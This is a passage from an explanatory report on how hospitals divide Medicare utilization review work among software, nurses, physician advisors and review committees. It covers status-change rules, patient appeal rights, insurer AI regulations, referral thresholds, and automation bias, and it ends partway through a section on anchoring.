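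Under the regulation, physician advisors can make these findings only as members of the committee, so a hospital that hires them through a contractor must first appoint them to the committee. Nurses have even less authority. In its *Clarification of Medicare Payment Policy* (2006), CMS explained that a case manager who is neither a physician nor licensed to admit patients cannot change a patient's status. But CMS encouraged hospitals to employ case managers to help apply admission criteria, pass information between physicians and the committee, and assist the committee in its decisions. Software can also do some of this work, but it has no more authority than a case manager.

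These protections apply only to a finding against the stay. No committee member has to approve the conclusion that a stay is necessary, and hospitals may review a sample of admissions. If Medicare pays the hospital at preset rates, the committee has to review the length of a stay only when it is unusually long. This regulation would allow a hospital to let software choose which charts a nurse opens, and even let it approve the other stays itself.

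That gap matters because language models tend to err in this direction. In the Korean drug tests, they approved many cases that lacked a required fact. The main legal safeguard against a wrong "inpatient" answer is that a practitioner with admitting privileges must order the admission, but that practitioner may be relying on the same software.

### Changing an inpatient to an outpatient

Condition Code 44 is a billing code for cases in which a physician ordered inpatient care but the hospital found, before billing Medicare, that the patient didn't meet the hospital's inpatient criteria. The committee that maintains hospital billing codes introduced it in April 2004. Until then, a hospital that found such a mistake could collect only for certain services, such as laboratory tests and X-rays. With the code, it can bill the whole visit as outpatient care.

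Noridian's *Inpatient to Outpatient Status Change*, guidance from one of the contractors that handle Medicare claims, lists the conditions for this change. The patient must still be in the hospital, and the hospital must not have submitted an inpatient claim. A physician must agree with the committee's finding, and the medical record must document that agreement. CMS specifies that this physician must be the practitioner responsible for the patient's care. The treating physician can't make the change alone. Becker's ASC Review's *CMS Posts Updated FAQs for Condition Code 44* reports that CMS requires the committee to make the determination, with the physician's concurrence.

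Two committee members can find that a stay was unnecessary over the treating physician's objection, but they can't change the patient's status to outpatient without that physician's agreement.

| Situation | Committee members needed for the finding | Can the status change? | What the hospital can bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in hospital, treating physician agrees | One | Yes | The whole visit as outpatient care |
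| Patient in hospital, treating physician gives no view | One | No | Limited Part B services |
| Patient in hospital, treating physician disagrees | Two | No | Limited Part B services |
| Patient has left | One or two | No | Limited Part B services |

Software could easily get the second row wrong. Suppose it sends the treating physician an automatic message that the committee doubts a stay, and the physician never replies. One member may then be able to make the finding, though it is debatable whether an unread message counts as a chance to present one's views. But silence doesn't count as agreement to a change of status, so a program that moves the case forward after two hours without a reply would produce an invalid outpatient claim.

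CMS requires hospitals to change a patient's status from inpatient to outpatient before discharge, so that the patient can learn what the change will cost. The agency gives the example of a patient who has already met her inpatient deductible and hears a month later that she owes outpatient coinsurance. Hospitals must also keep the original inpatient order in the record and document why they made the change, what care the patient received, and who took part in the decision. It would make sense to record the software's recommendation there too, but it can't replace the names of the people involved.

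A change of status also doesn't create observation care retroactively. In Noridian's example, a patient is admitted as an inpatient at noon on Sunday, and a physician orders observation at 2 p.m. on Monday. The patient counts as an outpatient from noon on Sunday, but the hospital can bill observation hours only from 2 p.m. on Monday.

Moving a patient the other way is simpler. When the woman with chest pain had an abnormal blood test on Sunday, her physician only had to write an inpatient order.

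### The patient's notice and appeal

Until recently, patients in traditional Medicare could not appeal when a hospital changed their status from inpatient to observation. CMS created an appeal process after losing a class action, *Barrows v. Becerra*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2022. CMS's *Medicare Program Appeal Rights for Certain Changes in Patient Status* (2024) set out the process, and hospitals have had to notify patients of it since February 14, 2025.

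The right applies only if the hospital admitted the patient as an inpatient and then changed her to an outpatient receiving observation during the same stay. A patient with Part B must also have spent at least three days in the hospital but fewer than three as an inpatient, according to Hall Render's *CMS Issues Notice and Appeal Instructions to Hospitals That Reclassify Patients* (2025). Patients without Part B have no minimum stay, probably because they may owe the full cost of an outpatient stay. RACmonitor's *Navigating Reclassification from Inpatient to Outpatient Observation* adds that the process excludes Medicare Advantage enrollees and anyone who receives no observation services after the change.

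Suppose the hospital changed the woman with chest pain back to observation on Tuesday, with her physician's agreement, and planned to send her home on Wednesday. She would qualify, because she arrived on Saturday and had been an inpatient only since Sunday. CMS's *Medicare Change of Status Notice (MCSN) Manual Instructions* (2024) requires the hospital to give her a standard two-page notice as soon as she becomes eligible, and at least four hours before she leaves. Staff must make sure she understands it, ask her to sign it, and keep a copy in her record. If she refuses to sign, they note the refusal, and she can still appeal.

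The patient appeals to the quality improvement organization for her state, by telephone or in writing. eCFR's *Expedited determination procedures when a beneficiary is reclassified*, the current text of the regulation, gives the hospital until noon the next day to send the records. The reviewers must ask for the patient's views and let the hospital explain why the change was right. They must decide within one calendar day of receiving the information. If she appeals before leaving the hospital, it can't bill her for the disputed services until the process ends. If she appeals later, the reviewers have two days to decide and she loses the billing protection.

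If she wins, she owes the inpatient deductible, and Medicare may cover care in a skilled nursing facility within 30 days of discharge, according to its patient guide, *Appeal when a hospital changes your status*. Sunday, Monday and Tuesday would count as the three inpatient days this coverage requires. If she loses, she pays the outpatient costs and has no nursing-facility coverage. She has until noon the day after she hears the decision to ask for a second review, and after that she can ask for a hearing before a judge.

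A hospital that changed her status because a score fell below a cutoff would have to defend the change with the evidence in her chart, so somebody needs to write down the clinical reason at the time. Somebody also needs to track which patients have become eligible, since a patient with Part B may qualify only when her third day arrives, well after the status change. Simple software is well suited to this tracking because it depends on dates and status orders that the hospital already stores.

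### The rules on insurers' algorithms

Medicare Advantage plans work under different rules. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to the plans, allows them to use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but an algorithm or AI can't be the sole basis for denying an inpatient admission or downgrading it to observation. The plan has to weigh the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes against the applicable coverage criteria. A plan violates the rule if it uses a tool that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's record.

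Under the memo, a plan may also write internal criteria where Medicare's own are incomplete, but it must publish them on a website with no paywall, and AI can't change them over time. These rules give a hospital's physician advisor good questions to ask in a peer-to-peer call, such as which published criterion the patient failed to meet and which facts in her chart the reviewer considered.

A separate regulation, 42 CFR 422.566 (as published by FindLaw), requires a physician or another suitable professional to review any full or partial denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The reviewer must have a current license and know Medicare's criteria. The regulation leaves plans free to approve requests automatically. It also doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend or what they must read, so it doesn't ensure that reviewers exercise real judgment.

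Federal policy has since moved toward fewer requirements. In April 2025, CMS declined to finalize a proposal to bar Medicare Advantage plans from discriminating through AI, according to Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. A year later, the agency rolled back some health equity requirements for the plans' utilization management, according to *CMS Releases CY27 MA and Part D Policy and Technical Changes*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Neither change removed the duty to consider the individual patient or to have a professional review denials.

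Other insurance has fewer federal rules specific to AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that a Medicaid managed care plan must have "an individual" with suitable expertise make its denials, but the rules don't mention AI. Private employers' plans must give claims a "full and fair" review, and federal regulators haven't explained what that means for AI. The Department of Labor sued one large claims administrator for denying claims in bulk without judging each on its merits. The case, which didn't necessarily involve AI, ended in a settlement and a fund for the patients.

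States have gone further. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers and allows only a physician or another qualified licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. KFF's survey of state laws enacted by late April 2026 gives examples of their requirements. The table lists one provision for each state, but each state's laws have others, and the laws overlap.

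| State | One requirement for insurers that use AI in utilization review |
|---|---|
| California | Assess and revise the tool periodically to keep it accurate and reliable |
| Illinois | Have a "clinical peer" make any denial based on medical necessity |
| Alabama | Base decisions on the enrollee's clinical history and circumstances |
| Utah | Disclose the use of AI to the public, regulators, network providers and enrollees |
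| Texas | Let the insurance commissioner inspect the system at any time |
| Maryland | Restrict the use of patient data beyond its intended purpose |
| Washington | Apply the tool fairly and without discrimination |

These laws reach fewer patients than the list suggests. Federal law exempts employers' self-insured plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance, from most state insurance rules. It also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Even where a state law applies, it usually covers judgments of medical necessity and may not cover administrative denials, so an insurer could still let software reject a hospital's claim over a missing code. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection to the states.

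The federal memo, the licensed-reviewer rule and the state utilization review laws in the table bind insurers and the companies that review cases for them. They don't govern a hospital that uses AI to check its own claims, unless the hospital or its medical group has agreed to review requests for an insurer. Hospitals must also obey some broader laws. The Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination covers hospitals that receive federal money, and Utah and Colorado have added general AI provisions to their consumer protection laws. In 2024, the Massachusetts attorney general published an advisory on how existing state law applies to anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI.

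The requirement that a hospital's own physicians make the decisions comes from 42 CFR 482.30 and Condition Code 44, not SB 1120. Both are much older than SB 1120 and don't mention software.

### Assigning each task

Federal rules specify the decision-maker for only a few utilization management tasks. The table marks those tasks "law" and gives a workable assignment for the rest.

| Task | Who prepares | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who answers for an error |
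|---|---|---|---|---|
| First status order (law) | Software shows the criteria; review nurse advises | Treating physician | Nobody by law | Treating physician |
| Check against screening criteria | Software matches the chart to the criteria | Review nurse | Treating physician, if the chart has a gap | Review nurse |
| Opinion on a disputed case | Review nurse, with the software's summary | Physician advisor | Treating physician | Physician advisor |
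| Finding that a stay is unnecessary (law) | Review nurse | One or two committee members | Treating physician | The members who made the finding |
| Change from inpatient to outpatient (law) | Review nurse | Committee, with the treating physician's agreement | Treating physician | Committee for the finding; treating physician for the order |
| Notice of appeal rights (law) | Software flags patients who may qualify | Review nurse confirms | Patient or representative | Review nurse |
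| Clinical summary for the insurer | Software drafts | Review nurse | Treating physician, if the facts are unclear | Review nurse |
| Peer-to-peer call | Software drafts the briefing | Physician advisor | Treating physician | Physician advisor |
| Appeal letter | Software drafts; review nurse adds claim details | Physician advisor | Treating physician, on disputed clinical facts | Physician advisor |
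| Accuracy of the software | Vendor tests it and reports changes | The hospital's AI committee | Review nurses and physician advisors | Vendor, to the hospital |

Federal rules set when the hospital must deliver the notice and who qualifies, but they let the hospital choose which employee does the work, so the nurse is only a sensible default.

Answering for an error means explaining it, correcting it, and fixing its cause. Legal liability is a separate matter. Medicare holds the hospital responsible for having the required review done, no matter which staff member made the error.

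The software prepares material in most rows, but it never appears in the last column. In its 2024 memo, CMS likewise made the Medicare Advantage plan, not the algorithm's maker, responsible for a tool's compliance with the coverage rules. No equivalent memo covers hospitals, but a hospital would be unwise to expect Medicare to accept a software recommendation as a defense.

Making the nurse answer for everything the software gets wrong would be unfair. Suppose a summary omits the note that a patient walked the corridor without pain, and the nurse sends the summary to the insurer. If she had time to read the chart and the hospital told her to check for omissions, she is partly responsible for the error. If the hospital gave her four minutes per case and told her the summary was complete, she was following instructions, and the hospital should answer for them. The vendor should answer to the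 hospital if its product failed to retrieve a note it was supposed to find.

The contract has to make it possible to establish who answers for a decision. A vendor that describes its product only as "decision support" can reply to any complaint that a nurse made the final decision. The hospital can instead ask the vendor to accept specific duties, such as giving notice before a model changes, investigating errors that staff report, and recording what the software displayed in each case. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the nurse overlooked a note or was never shown it.

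The table also shows when a hospital needs more than one physician. If the treating physician disputes a finding on a Sunday, two committee members must be available, and neither can have taken part in the patient's care. A hospital with a single physician advisor on call can't complete that step, even if its software prepares the case quickly.

### The discharge alert at Stanford

The best test of a defined handoff in utilization management is the Stanford trial of a discharge alert for short inpatient stays. The alert used a fixed rule and no AI. Oke and colleagues describe who had to do what after it appeared.

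The trial covered 37 non-surgical services at Stanford's two hospitals. Before designing it, the team traced the write-offs to two people who could have prevented them, the treating physician and the nurse case manager. If neither acted before discharge, the hospital would probably lose the money.

The alert went to both the physician and the nurse, with a request that the physician discuss the patient's status with the nurse. The nurse consulted the utilization management team, which reviewed the stay for medical necessity and sent a recommendation back through the nurse. If the team recommended observation and the physician agreed, the physician canceled the discharge and inpatient orders, ordered observation, and then ordered the discharge again. The physician could bypass the alert but had to give a reason.

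The nurses' notes showed that seven of the eight patients discharged as inpatients despite the alert met the inpatient criteria, which leaves one probable mistake. The researchers estimated 17 mistakes in the comparison group by assuming that the same share of patients met the criteria, so that number is less reliable.

The researchers valued the avoided write-offs at $329,088 a year. They multiplied 16 fewer write-offs per quarter by four, and then by $5,142, the average Medicare payment for a short inpatient stay. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because the hospital wasn't entitled to an inpatient payment for these patients with or without the alert. It gained the difference between billing the visit as outpatient care and billing only some ancillary services. It didn't receive the comprehensive observation payment either, because the patients left almost as soon as the physician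 ordered observation.

The later fall in write-offs is also weak evidence that the alert helped. List charges written off fell from about $1.0 million in fiscal year 2019 to $571,000 in 2023, but they had already dropped by three quarters between 2016 and 2018, before the trial started.

The randomized comparison is much stronger, although it can't separate the effect of the handoff from that of a simple reminder. A message to the physician alone might have achieved some of the same result. But Condition Code 44 requires both the committee's finding and the physician's agreement, so reminding only one of them couldn't have completed the change. Stanford's alert brought the committee and the physician together while the patient was still in the hospital.

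The alert has a downside for patients that the trial didn't measure. It flags only inpatients who might belong in observation, though the researchers suggest that a modified version could find observation patients who qualify as inpatients. Patients moved to observation after an alert will generally have no right to the new status appeal, because their stays are short and they receive almost no observation care after the change. The quality of the hospital's own review therefore matters more, because nobody outside the hospital is likely to check it at the patient's request.

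It also acts very late. CMS described Condition Code 44 as a remedy for occasional mistakes, such as a late-night weekend admission with no case manager on duty, and expected hospitals to need it less over time. If five of six patients who trigger an alert need a new status, the hospital should probably find out why the first review, within 24 hours of admission, missed them.

### How unclear roles fail

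In the one apparent failure in Stanford's alert group, the physician bypassed the alert with the comment "Will discuss with CM", meaning the case manager. The researchers found no note from the nurse, and the patient left as an inpatient. They couldn't establish why. The conversation may have happened without anyone recording it, or the physician may have expected the nurse to call, while the nurse took the bypass to mean that the physician had dealt with the matter.

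Sending an alert to two people makes this kind of failure possible, because each can see that the other received it. Oke and colleagues also warn that a busy physician may bypass the alert, and that a team without an available case manager may have nobody to receive it. Stanford has since extended the alert to a dedicated member of the utilization review staff, for all services and insurers. That person is responsible for following up when the first two don't, though the researchers note that this can add to the workload.

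AI can make the confusion worse because its output looks like a completed check. Suppose again that the software marks the woman with chest pain as meeting inpatient criteria when her chart has no plan for the night. The nurse assumes the physician saw the green mark and would have objected if the plan were missing. The physician assumes a nurse confirmed the mark. The case then appears to have been reviewed, though nobody has noticed that the plan is missing. If the screen showed "software match, nurse check pending" and named the nurse responsible, the physician would at least know that nobody had checked it yet.

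Overrides can also leave the wrong person answering for a decision. Suppose a patient's score indicates inpatient care, but the nurse reads the chart, finds that the patient is waiting only for a scan, and recommends observation. The physician advisor and treating physician agree. A month later, a finance manager reviews all the cases in which staff departed from the score and asks the nurse to explain the lost revenue. She only made a recommendation and had no authority to change the status, yet she has to answer for the change. The manager has also treated the score as the correct answer, although it was one piece of evidence and three people had reason to reject it.

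After a few such conversations, a sensible nurse will stop overriding the score. If she then agrees with a wrong score and Medicare takes back the payment, the hospital may blame her for not using her judgment. She can be faulted either way, and following the score is less work.

The hospital can prevent this by deciding in advance how it will judge such cases. It can ask whether the nurse's reason was sound given the evidence in the chart that day, regardless of what the insurer later did. It can also review a sample of cases in which she agreed with the score, since an error there is just as serious and much harder to detect. If the committee and the treating physician made the decision, the finance manager should take the question to them.

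## Which cases go to a nurse and which to a physician

Physician advisors can't read every chart, so a hospital needs a rule for which cases reach them. Usually a case goes to a physician advisor when it fails the nurse's checklist. Medicare requires this referral, according to *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services*, an article for case managers on the conditions that hospitals must meet.

Failing the checklist is weak evidence that a patient's status is wrong, though. Optum, which sells physician advisor services, reports that its advisors recommended inpatient status in 72% of cases that had failed the first screening. Hospitals presumably send Optum the cases they hope to bill as inpatient stays, so the share is probably lower among all failed cases. The rule also misses cases that pass the checklist by mistake, because they never reach a physician.

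### The routing procedure

Software can sort the cases before anyone opens a chart by matching each chart to the criteria, scoring it, and comparing the results with the physician's order. Each case then takes one of three routes.

| Route | Which cases | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Brief nurse check | The chart is complete, and the criteria, score and order all agree | Opens the passages behind the match, confirms the dates and the plan, and closes the case |
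| Full nurse review | Information is missing, the score is in the middle range, or the score and order conflict | Reads the chart and asks the treating physician for whatever is missing |
| Physician advisor | The nurse and treating physician disagree, somebody proposes a finding against the stay, or the insurer has refused to pay | Judges the case, talks to the treating physician, and takes it to the committee or the insurer |

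The woman with chest pain goes to full nurse review, however high her score, because her chart on Sunday morning has no plan for the night. The nurse calls the treating physician and closes the case once the physician adds the plan to the chart. If the physician instead expects to send her home that evening but wants to keep the inpatient order, the nurse refers the case to the physician advisor.

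A nurse should be able to send any case to the physician advisor, whatever its score. The software shouldn't be able to cancel a referral, partly because federal rules allow only physicians to rule against a stay.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when no physician advisor is available. Optum describes "gray cases" in which busy case managers accept the checklist result to avoid waiting for a physician. Optum proposes having software choose the referrals, which would stop nurses from quietly dropping them. But if the first physician doesn't answer, the referral would still need to go to a second, and it should stay open until one of them answers.

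Some hospitals let software classify the clearest cases without a nurse. Xsolis's Care Level Score runs from 0 to 157, and the company's *What is Precision Utilization Management?* describes arrangements with participating insurers in which every case above a high cutoff automatically becomes inpatient. Xsolis says hospitals typically find accuracy above 98% at scores of 131 or more, which could still mean nearly 20 errors in 1,000 cases. If the insurer has agreed to pay for those cases, an error is unlikely to lead to a denial. Traditional Medicare makes no such agreement, so a brief nurse check is much more valuable there.

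### Fixed triggers and scores

A fixed trigger sends a case for review whenever a set condition is met. The simplest in utilization management is a short stay, which CMS's *Hospital Patient Status Review Frequently Asked Questions* defines as fewer than two midnights after inpatient admission. CMS considers these stays a higher risk for improper payment, according to ICD10monitor's *CMS Transitions Inpatient Hospital Short-Stay Reviews to the MACs*. Medicare's contractors have nurses review them, with a medical director available, so a hospital that uses this trigger checks the same cases as the contractors in much the same way.

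The discharge alert can be very precise. In Stanford's trial, Oke and colleagues found that more than four in five alerts were for patients who then left under observation status, though staff would have caught some of these cases anyway. But the alert finds errors in only one direction, and only as the patient is about to leave.

A model can score every patient throughout the stay. Optum sells one that estimates the likelihood of inpatient admission, and hospitals use its scores to decide which cases nurses and physicians review first. The weakness is that a reviewer can't tell from the score alone whether the model's input included the necessary facts.

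Language models disagree about when to hold off on a decision, which is another reason to give missing information its own fixed trigger. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same information about 50 synthetic patients at four levels of completeness. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for another fact, or defer to a clinician. At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations, including 37 of the 50 where they had all the information. One model, Qwen, asked for more in half of those.

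If a hospital relies on the model to flag charts for nurses, the nurses' workload could therefore change a lot when the vendor changes models. A rule that sends nurses every chart without a plan for the night would avoid this problem, provided the software can reliably detect that the plan is missing.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even highly accurate medical models often fail to abstain when they are uncertain, but that giving them an explicit option to abstain helped. Hospitals should insist that criteria-matching software include a "can't tell" answer. That option isn't enough by itself, since the models in the Korean drug test had it and still approved many incomplete cases.

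A model's stated confidence isn't a good substitute either. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a small model for a probability between 0 and 1. More than 60% of the answers were either 1.0 or 0.95, so there was no clear way to pick out the most certain half of the cases.

Hiding the model's diagnosis and reasoning, and having the same model rate only whether the evidence was sufficient, gave better results. In 551 acute cases, the diagnosis was right in 98.9% of the half with the highest ratings, compared with 84% of all cases. But removing the imaging reports from 181 liver cancer records lowered accuracy in the top half from 98.9% to 84.6%. The model gave some patients the same wrong diagnosis in repeated runs. A score designed to measure missing evidence was a poor substitute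 for checking whether the record included the scan.

Disagreement between the score and the physician's order is another useful trigger, because at least one of them must be wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that two models were relatively reliable when they agreed that a patient could manage at home, but not when they agreed that a patient needed urgent review. A hospital should therefore check how often the score and order are both wrong, separately for inpatients and observation patients. Agreement is weaker evidence if the physician saw the score before writing the order.

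The sensible order is to apply the fixed triggers first and use the score to sort the remaining cases.

### What a score catches and misses

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases need a physician. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of the other 900 that it clears. With 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the tool flags 95 of the cases that need a physician and misses 5. It clears 630 of the other 900 and flags the remaining 270 unnecessarily.

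| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a physician | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Doesn't need a physician | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

If physicians review only the flagged cases, they read 365 charts instead of 1,000, and about one in four of those cases needs a physician. Of the 635 cleared cases, 5 needed a physician, or 0.8%. That is far below the 10% rate among all cases, but a busy hospital would still miss some of these cases every week.

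The share of flagged cases with a real problem depends heavily on how common the problem is. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested GPT-4o mini at Stanford as a screen for surgical infections. They used the notes of 5,299 surgical patients, 146 of whom had infections that staff had already identified. The model flagged all 146 (100% sensitivity) and 1,576 patients without a confirmed infection (69.4% specificity). Its specificity was almost the same as that of the tool in this example, but because infections were rare, only 8.5% of the flagged patients had one, a much smaller share than in the example.

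The model would still have cut the number of patients staff had to review from 5,299 to 1,722, a reduction that Miranti and colleagues give as 66% (their counts work out to 67.5%). Many of the false alarms came from harmless fluid collections, ordinary wound drainage, and infections that were the reason for the operation. A reviewer can rule these out fairly easily, which makes a high rate of false alarms more tolerable.

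The perfect sensitivity may be an overestimate. A tool that misses 2% of infections would still catch all 146 about one time in 20. Stanford's staff had also used older screening software to find the infections, so any infection that software missed would not count against the new model. Miranti and colleagues warn that the saving may be overstated too, because Stanford already filtered its charts before manual review. The two reviewers they interviewed liked having an "extra set of eyes" but pointed out that the model was not given laboratory results.

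Choosing a cutoff means trading misses for false alarms, and for Mount Sinai's admission model that trade can be steep. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports how the model performed at several cutoffs on the 46,912 test visits.

| Flag patients with a probability of at least | Admissions caught | Patients flagged | Overall accuracy |
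|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.3% | 24,633 | 64.7% |
| 30% | 70.8% | 10,650 | 85.4% |
| 50% | 45.3% | 5,367 | 86.7% |

The most accurate of these cutoffs missed more than half of the admissions. Most patients went home, so the model could score well on accuracy by rarely predicting admission. Most utilization management cases don't need a physician, so a hospital that chose a tool by its accuracy alone could similarly end up with one that misses many of the cases that do.

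### Setting the referral threshold

To choose a cutoff by cost, the hospital needs a well-calibrated score, meaning one that it can treat as a probability. A model can rank cases correctly and still be badly calibrated. Mount Sinai's hospitals admitted 24% of the patients the model scored between 20% and 30%, which is about right. But they admitted 65% of those it scored between 50% and 60%, so its scores in that range were too low. The hospital can't treat a score from 0 to 157 as a probability until it has checked how often past cases with each score had the predicted outcome.

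Let p be the probability that a case has a problem, C the cost of reviewing it, and L the loss that a review would prevent if the problem exists. A review costs C and prevents an expected loss of p × L, so referral is worth the cost when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

For a patient in observation who may qualify as an inpatient, the average Medicare payments that Oke and colleagues quote for the two statuses differ by about $3,400. A review won't always recover that money, because the patient may leave first or the treating physician may disagree. If it succeeds half the time, L is $1,700. If a physician's review costs $100, the threshold is 100/1,700, or about 6%. A case with a 10% chance of a problem has an expected saving of $170, so the hospital should refer it. At a 3% chance, the expected saving is $51, less than the cost of the review.

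Decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical tests, uses the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. A 20% risk is odds of one to four, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The hospital's 6% threshold is odds of about one to 16, so the hospital should accept up to about 16 unnecessary reviews to find one problem.

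*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recommends comparing any model with acting on every case and with acting on none. In the 1,000-case example, the model is clearly better than both when a physician review costs $100. Physicians who review only the 365 flagged cases prevent $161,500 in losses at a cost of $36,500, for a net gain of $125,000. If they review all 1,000, they prevent $170,000 at a cost of $100,000, and the net gain falls to $70,000.

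If a review cost only $10, however, checking everyone would be slightly better than using the tool. This is the financial argument for a brief nurse check of the cleared cases. The five missed problems are worth $8,500, so checking all 635 cleared cases pays for itself if the nurse catches all five and each check costs less than about $13. If the nurse catches fewer, the checks have to cost less.

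The formula also assumes that a physician is always free to do the next review. On a Sunday with one physician advisor on call, each review delays another. The hospital then has to raise the threshold or pay for more physician time, and it should record how many cases above the original threshold went unreviewed.

Hospitals use probability thresholds for this kind of work. *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities* describes how the Veterans Affairs health system screened 12,927 heart device procedures for infection. Staff manually reviewed only the 334 cases with a probability of at least 10%. In a later test on a sample of 100 charts, generative AI found all 50 infections but got the timing or the responsible procedure wrong in 7. Such timing errors would be a serious problem in a status review that depends on counting midnights.

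A cutoff that works at one hospital may fail at another, so each hospital needs to test it on its own cases. Qiu and colleagues propose deciding in advance what share of cases the software may clear, and then measuring how often it clears cases correctly in a local sample. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for that accuracy to reach 95%, not just the measured accuracy. If the sample has 300 cases and the software clears half of them, it can be wrong on no more than 3 of those 150.

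Their model usually passed this test on common acute illnesses. On acute abdominal pain, it usually had to run each case five times to pass. On a mix of cases from many specialties, it never passed, even when the requirement was lowered to 90%. Two larger models also failed on this mix. When a model failed, the procedure sent every case to a clinician. Hospitals should be prepared for the same result with some groups of patients.

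### What a financial threshold leaves out

The formula gives a bad answer when the hospital profits from the mistake. Suppose a physician has admitted a patient who qualifies only for observation. Medicare overpays by about $3,400, and the hospital loses the money only if an auditor finds the error. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected loss is $68, which is less than the $100 a review costs. By this reasoning, the hospital should bill the case without review even if it knows the status is wrong. But knowingly billing Medicare for a stay that doesn't qualify is illegal, however unlikely an audit is.

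Audit risk also changes far more than the hospital's duties do. Medicare's recovery auditors recovered $3.8 billion in 2013 but only $24 million in 2017, according to Oke and colleagues. A threshold based on the risk of repayment would have let through many more wrong claims in 2017 than in 2013, even though hospitals' duty to bill correctly had not changed.

Patients' losses don't appear in the hospital's accounts either. If the woman with chest pain needs a nursing facility, a wrong observation status could leave her to pay the whole bill. A CMS rule published in the Federal Register (2024) lets some patients appeal status changes going back to January 1, 2009, including changes that led to the loss of nursing-facility coverage. A hospital could add an estimate of her bill to L, which would lower the threshold. That would be better than ignoring the bill, but the hospital would still be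 weighing its own review costs against a patient's access to care.

Software that ranks cases by revenue makes these omissions more important. Iodine Software (2025) describes a product that prioritizes cases by the probability of a status change and the "financial opportunity". In its example, a nurse starts with an observation patient who probably qualifies as an inpatient, and one status change brings in $5,000. This order is reasonable if the nurse will review every case on the list. If she only reaches the top half, a patient wrongly admitted as an inpatient may never get a review, because correcting the patient's status would bring in no money.

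So the hospital should send some cases for review whatever their score. These include likely overpayments, proposed changes from inpatient to observation, and cases where the patient's nursing-facility coverage depends on their status. The financial threshold suits the other cases, where the hospital's own money is mainly at stake.

### When a person doesn't improve the prediction

The routing procedure is based on the assumption that nurses and physicians who review a case will improve on the software's answer. The Mount Sinai study is evidence that they don't always. At the end of triage, 574 nurses at six hospitals recorded whether they expected each patient to need admission. At a 30% cutoff, the model was only slightly more accurate than the nurses (85.4% against 81.6%), and predicting that every patient would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time. But the model also identified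 more of the admissions (70.8% against 64.8%) and had fewer false alarms.

Nover and colleagues then combined the nurses' answers with the model's. At the 50% cutoff, accuracy was 86.7% for the model alone and 86.2% for the combination. In Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, one of the researchers welcomed the finding that AI could "stand on its own in making complex predictions".

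That reading is fair for this task, but the test gave the nurses little chance to help. They could only answer yes or no, so a nurse who was nearly certain counted the same as one who was guessing. The combined method predicted admission only when more than half of the votes favored it. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, a nurse could block a predicted admission but never add one. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a simple score overall but better when they were confident. That study suggested letting nurses overrule the score only when they feel certain.

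The model also relied on the nurses' judgment. Its inputs included the triage notes and the severity rating from triage, which was one of its three strongest predictors. The nurse's yes or no therefore partly repeated information the model already had. Although that answer added nothing, the model might still have done worse without the nurses.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a better way to test whether people have information that an algorithm lacks. They studied emergency patients with digestive tract bleeding and paired those with nearly identical inputs to a standard risk score. They then randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the score's inputs, the swapped decisions should have matched the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions matched better, although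 the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians overall. A less accurate person can still have useful information, but the hospital needs a good way to combine it with the score.

For utilization management, the Mount Sinai result is a good reason not to pay nurses to reread the data the software has already used and make a second prediction. Physicians are still needed where the law requires them, and a wrong prediction about whether a patient will need a bed has different consequences from a wrong bill. A nurse is most likely to improve on the software when she can find out something that isn't in the chart, such as what the treating physician plans for that night.

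## How to keep human review independent of the software

A nurse can use information the software missed to correct it, but only if she forms her own view of the case. Suppose the AI summary for the woman with chest pain lists her abnormal blood test but omits her physician's note that she can go home on Sunday evening if the next test is stable. A nurse and a physician advisor who read only this summary will probably both agree that the patient needs to stay another night. The record will then show two human reviews, but the second will have added almost nothing because both reviewers relied on the same incomplete summary.

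### How a review becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer may adopt a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the software raised no alert. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied wrong recommendations with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Their accuracy improved overall, but the researchers calculated that experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier research in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

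Anchoring is the pull of the first number or account a person sees. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

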